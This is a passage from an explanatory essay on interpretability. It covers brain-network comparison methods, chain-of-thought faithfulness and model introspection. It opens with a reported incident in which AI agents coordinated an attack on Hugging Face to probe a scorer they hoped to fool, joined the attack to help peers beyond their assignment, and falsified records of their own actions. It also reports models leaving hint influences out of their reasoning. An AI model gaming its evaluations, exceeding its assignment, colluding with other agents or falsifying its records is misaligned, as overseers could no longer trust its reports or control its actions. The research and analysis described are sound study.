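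METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents' work. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI hadn't set it up to do. Stolen answers would have been of little use to these agents, but information about the scorer might have helped them fool it. METR's explanation fits what the agents wrote better than the theory that they were after answers.

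The transcripts also contained reasons for joining the attack. Agents recognised that it was outside their assignment, but they expected it to help the group look for a way to cheat, and they generally tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

METR described its answers as preliminary and was less confident about them than about simpler incidents. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that they had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases METR found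 were small and obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

The conclusion about motive also lacks an experimental test. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query, so it could not, for example, tell new copies of that model how the scorer worked and see whether they still joined an attack. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other.

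Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR did not know, and activity on the board fell sharply. This was something like an accidental ablation. All eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then, but so many others stopped with them that nobody can tell from this whether the group depended on its coordinators.

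### The argument from complexity

METR explained the attack without examining any weights. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should study individual networks in a similar way, from the top down, because networks are complex systems with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up the contribution of every nerve cell.

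They also argue that an advanced model may be too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may have to fit into a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a Google DeepMind team that spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. They also note that DeepMind's researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which identifies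 patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour.

Neither Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compression nor the argument about size rules out a short explanation of a single answer or ability. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because someone who wants a guarantee of safety can't know in advance which details they can leave out.

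*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues, against critics, that looking for mechanisms does not require starting from the smallest parts. A nerve cell's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism, and it also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other.

This is a good reply, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they do talk about fronts and areas of high pressure, which are parts of the weather with effects of their own. Researchers can also change the patterns in representation engineering and see what happens. If changing one of them makes a model more honest, that is evidence about a cause inside the model, whatever the method is called. But the reply only shows that mechanisms can exist at a higher level. Researchers still have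 to examine a given network to find out whether it has any that people can understand.

Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that complexity has not made biologists give up. The comparison is fair for experiments, since a researcher can repeat a network's calculation exactly and change any number in it, but easy experiments don't guarantee a short explanation. Potts also concedes that he can't point to a success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. To judge a model's risk in the near term, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave.

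Long tasks are even harder to explain in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace. Many of the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face are millions of tokens long.

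## Comparing a network with a brain

Researchers who can't find separate parts in a network can still compare its activity as a whole with that of another distributed system, usually a brain. They show both systems the same pictures or text and measure how well the responses agree.

### What the comparison is for

A researcher may compare a network with a brain to explain the brain, the network, or what they have in common. Edge detectors, which occur in both the visual area V1 and the early layers of image networks, can serve any of these aims. A neuroscientist can use the network to study how V1 cells might contribute to recognition. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar unit in a network can check whether it behaves like a V1 cell, which biologists have studied for decades. Explaining why both systems have edge detectors requires a reason that applies to both, such as the kind of images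 they process.

Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, argues that an explanation answers a why-question and that the question should specify its scope. "Why do these units appear in networks of this design?" and "Why do they appear in both networks and brains?" may have different answers. Thompson also reports a common complaint that comparing networks with brains replaces one black box with another. If nobody knows what a brain area does, finding that it resembles a network layer explains neither the area nor the layer.

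### Predicting recordings from activations

An *encoding model* predicts a brain's response to a stimulus from a network's activations, whereas decoding goes from the brain's response to the stimulus. For one recording site, such as a nerve cell or a voxel of a brain scan, the prediction for stimulus x is

r̂(x) = w·h(x) + b

where h(x) is the list of activations in one layer. A program chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

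Σ (r(x) − r̂(x))² + λ‖w‖²

where r(x) is the recorded response. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a layer with thousands of units could fit a few hundred responses perfectly by chance. As with a linear probe, the network's own weights stay fixed and the test uses held-out stimuli. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) used scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. The researchers fitted a model for each voxel on nine stories and tested it on a tenth. Blood flow lags behind nerve activity, so they gave each model four copies of the activations, delayed by about two to eight seconds.

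No model can predict the random part of a recording. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could reach, and often divide a model's score by it, so a correlation of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.6 becomes 0.5. A high score doesn't require single units to match single cells. With the two-unit code, for example, an encoding model could perfectly predict a cell that responds only to redness by adding the two units.

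### Comparing distances between stimuli

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, avoids fitting weights. It measures how different a system's responses to each pair of stimuli are, and asks whether the same pairs are far apart in the other system. The distance between stimuli i and j is often

dᵢⱼ = 1 − correlation(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the system's patterns of activity for the two stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the network's list of distances and the brain's.

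Suppose a brain area and a network are shown photographs of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, which form six pairs. For simplicity, each system responds to a photograph with a single number, and the distance between two photographs is the difference between their numbers. The brain area responds only to shape, with 0 for the cat, 1 for the dog, 4 for the car and 6 for the bus. The network responds only to the position of a small dot added to each photograph. The dot's distance from the left edge is 0 centimetres for the cat, 2 for the dog, 5 for the car and 6 for the bus. The last column of the table shows the effect of swapping the dots on the dog and car photographs.

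| Pair | Brain | Network | Network, two dots exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Cat and bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog and car | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog and bus | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Car and bus | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each column has an average of 3.5. To correlate two columns, we subtract 3.5 from every entry, multiply the results row by row and add them up. For the brain and the original network this gives 15.5. Each column's squared differences from 3.5 add up to 17.5, so the correlation is

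15.5/17.5 ≈ 0.89

The score is high because the dots happened to lie in nearly the same arrangement as the shapes, even though the two systems respond to entirely different features. After the exchange, the sum is −2.5 and the score is −0.14, although the objects and the brain's responses have not changed. Changing the dots shows what the network responds to, which the first score could not show.

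### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares similarities instead of distances. In its simplest form, a program subtracts each system's average pattern from all its patterns. It then computes Kᵢⱼ, the sum of products of the brain's patterns for stimuli i and j, and Lᵢⱼ, the same quantity for the network. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with the sums running over all i and j. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0.96 with the original dots and 0.34 after the exchange. So for the same exchanged dots, RSA gives a slightly negative score and CKA a moderate positive one.

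The methods also differ in which changes affect their scores. Suppose one system has a unit for redness and a unit for roundness, and another uses the two-unit code. CKA gives them a perfect score because the code only rotates the axes. If one unit's activations then became ten times larger, CKA could fall sharply, whereas an encoding model could largely compensate by giving that unit a smaller weight. Neither method is wrong, but a claim that a network is "70% brain-like" means little unless we know which measure was used.

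### Early results on vision and language

Modern comparisons began with vision. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues, and separately Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, compared networks with recordings from the visual cortex. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare responses to pictures from six categories, with single-cell recordings from macaques and brain scans of people. Yamins and colleagues fitted encoding models. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) recount in *Contravariance Theory* that the networks learned their tasks without any brain data, yet weighted sums of their units matched the brain's responses, and networks that did better at their tasks matched the brain better. Early layers tended to match early visual areas, and later layers matched later ones.

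In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues introduced *Brain-Score*, a set of tests that ranks networks by how well they predict primate brains and behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes a version with five parts. Two use 315 texture images, with recordings from 102 cells in V1 and 103 in the next area, V2. Two more use 2,560 images, with recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area important for recognising objects. For each area, a program fits an encoding model on 90% of the images and tests it on the rest, ten times over. The fifth part checks whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. Researchers had submitted over 200 networks by the time Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues published *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* in 2023.

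Research on language took a similar path. Jain and Huth (2018) added the context of each word to encoding models of brain scans, and later work compared families of language models. Yamins and Nayebi report the same link between a model's performance and its match with the brain's language areas. The experiments vary in size. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) combines data from three people who listened to many spoken stories, 49 who listened to *The Little Prince*, and ten who read short passages one sentence at a time.

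### Whether better networks still predict brains better

Linsley, Feng and Serre found on three benchmarks that vision networks' agreement with primates has levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as the networks reached or passed human accuracy (*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, 2025). They suggest that the networks may now use visual strategies that primates don't.

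Gokce and Schrimpf tested the effect of scale by training over 600 networks under controlled conditions. If C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the average scores followed

neural: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

where 1 is the best possible score. By these formulas, going from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations raises the neural score from 0.42 to 0.46 and the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60. More training would eventually make such networks confuse the same objects as primates, but they would still predict the recordings only about half as well as possible. More training images helped more than larger networks did. Some convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, had high neural scores before any training.

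*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that accuracy correlated positively with brain alignment across 594 vision models (r = 0.53) and across 36 language models. This seems to conflict with a plateau among the best networks, but the paper also reports that the relation is logarithmic, and a correlation across hundreds of networks, many of them mediocre, is compatible with such a plateau. The correlation for vision models also leaves about 72% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.53² ≈ 0.72).

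The networks that best match brain activity are hard to rank. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching more than a thousand three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video without labels, scored highest overall. The image-and-text network CLIP and a model that learns three-dimensional structure were also among the best, and for most brain areas several models were statistically about as good as the best one. With encoding models, the best networks predicted a person's responses as well as other people's brains did, or better. This doesn't mean the networks are more humanlike than other people, because scans of other people contain noise and a network's activations don't, which may give the network an advantage. RSA scores showed no similar ceiling.

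A larger language model can score higher at predicting brain activity just because it gives the encoding model more numbers to work with. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work in which prediction improved with the logarithm of model size. It also cites a study that controlled for dimensions by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. With this control, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed.

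The choice of layer also matters. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that larger vision models did not consistently improve the decoding of brain activity when researchers used the final layer, but did when they used the best intermediate layer. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared vision and language models with networks trained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. Many pairs matched better than chance, but larger EEG networks did not match better than smaller ones. All the stimuli came from one television series, which the researchers think may have made the matches fragile.

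Among the networks of the 2010s, the more capable ones were also better at predicting a brain. That rule no longer identifies the best model, especially in vision, so someone who wants to predict a brain can't simply choose the most capable network available.

### Why networks and brains might converge

When networks and brains resemble each other, it may be because they solve similar problems. According to the *contravariance principle*, proposed in 2024, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks fit this idea, since the number of explanations per logic gate fell as the networks had to learn more gates.

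Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. Two layers are *weakly* aligned if weighted sums and constants turn one layer's activity into the other's. They are *strongly* aligned if the units themselves match, apart from their order and scale. Suppose that a layer has d units and that any solution to the task needs the threshold, or other nonlinearity, of at least m of them. If two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, the share of units that match is at least

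m/d

With 100 units and a task that needs 80 of them, at least 80% must match.

The two-unit code shows why. One network has a unit for redness (a) and a unit for roundness (b), and another carries the same information as u₁ and u₂. Before the threshold at zero, weighted sums can convert either version into the other. The threshold doesn't change a or b, because neither is negative, but it sets u₂ to zero whenever b is greater than a. For those inputs, the second network keeps only a + b, and no weighted sum can recover a and b from that. Networks that match both before and after their thresholds must therefore apply them along the same directions. A further theorem shows that, under similar conditions, a match at the last layer implies a match at every earlier layer.

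Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable on hard tasks, and that the choice of measure then matters little. The theorems support this for networks without spare units. Language models have spare capacity, as their self-repair after ablations shows, and nobody has shown that a brain is minimal or that it solves the same task as an image classifier. Höfling and colleagues also found that the measures still disagree in practice. The plateau that Linsley and colleagues describe is another problem for Yamins and Nayebi's view, which implies that a network should become more like the brain as it gets better at the brain's own task. A defender could reply that labelling photographs isn't that task.

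### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Bowers and colleagues object that a good prediction doesn't require a shared mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although the two work in different ways. Networks are especially prone to this problem because they often rely on *shortcuts*, features that happen to correlate with the right answer. When researchers added single pixels to photographs in positions that correlated with the category, networks learned to classify the photographs by the pixels and ignore the objects, even when people could barely see the pixels.

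Dujmović and colleagues (2022) ran a real version of the dots example with such networks. They trained a network on photographs with added patches of pixels and compared it with recordings from macaque IT. Moving the patches raised or lowered the RSA score. With some placements, the network scored as high as one trained on ordinary photographs. In later work, unpublished when Bowers and colleagues described it, encoding models also predicted the responses of the monkeys' cells much better when the images contained the patches. Presumably the patches indicated each object's category, which also affects the cells' responses.

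The experiment shows that a high score can mislead, but not how often. Ordinary photographs have no added patches, but they have natural equivalents, because an object's texture usually goes with its shape. Given a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, people answer "cat", while many networks classify it by texture. A network could therefore use texture to predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape, as long as the test images never pair one object's shape with another's texture.

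A stricter test looks for images that a network treats as the same and people don't. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes one in which researchers rearranged the parts of an object, for example by moving one part from above another to below it. People then classified the object differently, but the network did not. Bowers and colleagues complain that Brain-Score removes such comparisons. One of its behavioural datasets includes both photographs and line drawings, to separate the effects of shape and texture, but the benchmark averages the results across them.

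They also doubt the rankings. When they wrote, the tests for IT relied on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Networks' scores on the two tests for V1 had a correlation of only 0.42, and one network ranked in the top ten on the first test, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on the second, with 0.245. These problems are reasons to collect more data and design better tests, but they don't by themselves show that networks are poor models.

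Höfling and colleagues offer a partial remedy that uses ordinary recordings. They score a layer against every visual area, not just the one it is supposed to resemble, and compare the pattern of scores with the one a real brain area produces. Suppose one person's V1 scores 0.6 with other people's V1, 0.4 with their V2 and 0.1 with their MT, the area known for motion. A layer that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 matches V1 as well as a brain does but has the wrong pattern. The brain areas' patterns were very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them, and networks that tied on a single area had sharply different patterns. A network that relied on a shortcut could still pass if the shortcut produced the right pattern, so this test doesn't replace experiments that change the images.

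### When a network explains a brain

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that some networks are mechanistic explanations of the visual system. They start from Kaplan and Craver's condition that a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables correspond to the mechanism's causal relations. A network trained on a computer seems to fail this condition because it has no electrical spikes or brain chemistry.

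Cao and Yamins reply that neuroscientists leave out such details too, whenever they describe a cell by its rate of firing. They propose two tests of whether a model has kept enough. It must be *runnable*, meaning that it takes new inputs of the kind the brain receives and produces the behaviour in question. Its parts must also correspond to the brain's under the same kind of translation that maps one animal's brain onto another's. No two monkeys have matching sets of cells, so researchers may have to predict one monkey's cell from a weighted sum of another's:

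n_T(x) ≈ a₁n₁(x) + a₂n₂(x) + … + a_M n_M(x)

If using weighted sums is an acceptable way to show that two monkeys have the same visual area, it should be acceptable for a network and a monkey. The method rules out some matches. By this measure, V4 in one monkey resembles V4 in another much more than it resembles IT in the same monkey. A huge network with a single hidden layer would fail the test even if it recognised objects perfectly, because it has no stages that correspond to the successive visual areas.

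This is a good answer to the charge that encoding models are mere curve fitting. It also rules out the network that relies on patches of pixels to classify images, because that network would fail the first test when given photographs without the patches. But an average benchmark score wouldn't reveal that failure, so applying Cao and Yamins' own standard requires the sort of experiment that Bowers and colleagues want.

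The second test is harder to apply. If weighted sums are the right translation, several very different networks now match people's brains as well as other brains do, yet they can't all be accurate in detail. Cao and Yamins allow for this by recommending the strictest translation that still works between animals. They suspect that weighted sums are too loose for V1 and even for IT. When they wrote, no experiment had recorded enough cells to identify the strictest workable translation.

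Thompson's distinctions show that the two sides are partly answering different questions. When statisticians say that a model "explains" 50% of the variance in a recording, they mean only that it predicts that much, and the prediction may be unrelated to what someone wanted explained. A *constitutive* explanation describes how the parts of a system produce what it does now. An *etiological* explanation describes how the system came to be that way, as Lillicrap and Kording proposed to do for trained networks. Much of the work comparing trained networks with brains is etiological, and a network can succeed as this kind of explanation even if its parts differ from the brain's.

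Such an explanation still has to be based on the right causes. Bowers and colleagues question whether evolution and experience have shaped human vision to classify objects. If they haven't, a network trained to classify objects explains less about why the visual system is as it is, even if it predicts brain recordings well.

Some controlled experiments have favoured networks more than Bowers and colleagues' criticism might suggest. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that popular networks were unusually bad at recognising objects covered in fine, random noise, and less affected than people by smoother noise. After training on noisy images, the networks predicted how much noise people could tolerate in each image and matched brain scans better. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and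 accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks reproduced a pattern seen in people when researchers varied a property of the image called energy, but that the similarity may have come from the image itself rather than a shared mechanism.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, one that can cover cognition as a whole as well as individual findings. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, think both sides first need to decide which human abilities a model has to reproduce. Unless they decide whether a model of object recognition should be subject to visual illusions, they can't tell whether failing to reproduce one counts against it.

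### Using a brain to explain a network

The dispute is mostly about explaining brains. For someone explaining a network, a match with a brain region is mainly a source of hypotheses. If a layer resembles V1, researchers can test its units with edges at different angles, remove the units that respond, and see which classifications change. If a layer of a language model resembles a region whose function nobody knows, the match doesn't suggest a test like this.

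Researchers can also change how brain-like a network is. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes versions of the language model BERT trained either to keep or to lose their match with brain scans of people reading *Harry Potter*. For six of the participants, the match fell significantly in the version trained to lose it, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they modeled language. This suggests that whatever the encoding models had picked up was not essential for predicting words. BERT may still need it for other tasks, or may have kept it in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum.

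## Asking the system to explain itself

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will usually reply with a fluent explanation. People do the same when asked about their choices. In both cases the explanation is another output, and the processes that produced it may differ from those that produced the answer or choice.

### What reaches the part that reports

In a network without central control, no part makes the whole decision, so no part automatically has a record of how the network reached it. Suppose one group of units scores a loan application by adding 4 points for income and 1 for postcode, and passes on only the total. The units that produce the explanation receive a 5, as they would if income had contributed 1 point and postcode 4. If explanations in the training data usually mention income, the network will learn to output "because of your income" in both cases.

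A controller that kept no record wouldn't solve this problem, and a distributed system could avoid it by passing on both scores. In a language model, later tokens can draw on activity from earlier ones, so some of the relevant information may be available. But ordinary training doesn't compare an explanation with the activity that produced the answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, but its attribution graph showed a different method.

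### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

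In a 1931 experiment, Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Some people had first seen a different hint, which Maier knew to be useless, and all of them credited that one instead.

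According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause their response. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no better than an outsider's guess. Such guesses are often right, so an accurate report doesn't prove that someone has observed their own mental processes.

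Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of one study found clear evidence that people did have some access to these processes. Shoppers in the stockings experiment would also have found it hard to report the effect of position, because it shows up only across many people's choices. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take a middle position in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accepting that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow thinking that proceeds one step at a time.

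Split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy, provide a more dramatic example. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he replied that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this kind of sincere but made-up explanation *confabulation*.

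Very few people have had this operation, and all of them already had severe epilepsy. In later experiments, some of them could report things shown to either half, so the halves may be less separate than the story suggests. The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason without access to the cause, but an intact brain has connections that this patient had lost.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

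An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads it while writing the rest, so it can affect the result. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a chain of thought as how closely its steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

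A chain of thought can be unfaithful because the model would have given the same answer without it. To check this, researchers cut the text short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the answer's dependence on the text varied greatly between tasks. Researchers can also ask two questions that can't both be answered "yes", such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. If the model answers "yes" to both and gives a different argument each time, something other than the arguments probably determined the answers.

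A chain of thought can also contribute to the answer but leave out an important cause.

### The hint test

To look for such omissions, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and calculate

acknowledgement rate = cases that mention the hint's influence / cases the hint changed

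If a hint changes 100 of 500 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 40 of those 100, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 400 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

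Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1 again, on 498 questions and six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates also depend partly on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the 89.9% is not directly comparable with the earlier 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

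A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword can also appear in a sentence that dismisses the hint, so the numbers don't establish suppression. They show that someone who reads only the answer will often miss a cause that the chain of thought mentions.

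Models may also acknowledge some kinds of hints more often than others. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A good score on one type of hint doesn't guarantee that a model will disclose other influences. But incomplete text can still help people monitor a model. METR learned a great deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face by reading their chains of thought, even though some agents had falsified parts of their records.

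### Detecting a planted concept

Hint tests concern causes in the input. To test reports about internal activity, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, steered models towards a known concept and asked whether they noticed. For the concept "dust", the direction was

d = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

where h(dust) is the activity after the prompt "Tell me about dust". The model read that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, and then had to say whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model gave a coherent answer, said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before writing the concept's name. The last condition prevents the model from working out the concept by reading its own answer.

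At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. To check whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. It did not say yes to these more often with an injection. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants often reported injections that hadn't happened, and did no better overall than if they had detected nothing.

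No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose someone planted a concept in one of every 100 conversations. At a 3% false-alarm rate and a 20% success rate, the system would produce about 15 false alarms for every correct detection. A successful experiment on planted concepts therefore doesn't mean we can trust a rare report of something unusual.

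The reports also contained details that nobody could check, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey treats only the detection and the concept's name as supported, and suspects the rest may be confabulated.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was evidently using its earlier activity to judge whether it had intended the word, and changing that activity led it to wrongly call the word intentional. So a report can depend on internal activity and still be wrong about the cause of an output.

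A model's answers may also deny something that can be detected in its internal activity. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the model Qwen-32B while it processed earlier parts of a conversation. Its answers normally denied noticing anything, although signs of detection were visible in its layers and faded only near the final ones. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The denials depended heavily on the prompt, so they were poor evidence that the model had no information about the planted concepts.

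### A shared channel for report

A network that can report only some of its activity may carry that part differently from the rest. *Global workspace theory* proposes such a difference for brains. Many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of those processes can read.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They began by finding directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer they computed

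J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. They averaged over a thousand prompts to find what an activity generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one context. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual output weights gives a score for every token. The activity that a small number of these word directions can describe is called the *J-space*, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation at any layer.

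When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the "soccer" direction was active in the J-space before the model named it. Replacing that direction with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. The same directions also take part in silent reasoning, which is more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

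Many processes can also use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The method has directions only for single tokens, which may explain some of the failures.

Other processing bypasses the J-space. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although no line length appeared in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, the question brought numbers into the J-space. Swapping those numbers changed the answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on the line breaks. The model can therefore report a length correctly without its report coming from the process that determined where to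 break the line.

Suppressing the J-space harmed the model's performance on maths problems much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps seems to reduce the model's need for the J-space. This is some evidence that a chain of thought can help produce the answer, even if it omits other causes.

### What the channel shows about control and experience

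A shared channel, such as the message board in METR's investigation, connects the parts of a system without controlling what they do. The contents of the J-space influence the model's answers, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what determines which contents enter it. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, point out that the J-space has no units of its own. It uses directions across the same units that carry everything else, so it is also a distributed code.

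They also list differences from the brain's workspace. Recurrent connections sustain that workspace, whereas a language model's activity runs only forwards while it processes a single token. In brains, information enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden all-or-nothing jump in activity. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two country names, its middle layers settled sharply on one of them, but Dehaene and Naccache don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

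Whether this bears on experience depends on the theory one accepts. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, though they urge caution about comparing Claude with a human mind. Other theories require recurrent processing or a biological body. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Suppressing part of the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own "experience" flat and mechanical, but it had the same effect on its descriptions of a person waiting for bad news. The result shows what the model needs to write about anyone's experience, but not whether the model has experiences.

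### Testing what a system reports about itself

Self-reports are a good source of hypotheses because they are easy to obtain and may include a cause that no researcher had considered. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan, and its stated reason is the applicant's debts. The lender can lower the debts on the form and run the model again to see whether the recommendation changes. If the explanation includes an intermediate step, researchers can swap the fact from that step inside the network, as they did with Texas and California, and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

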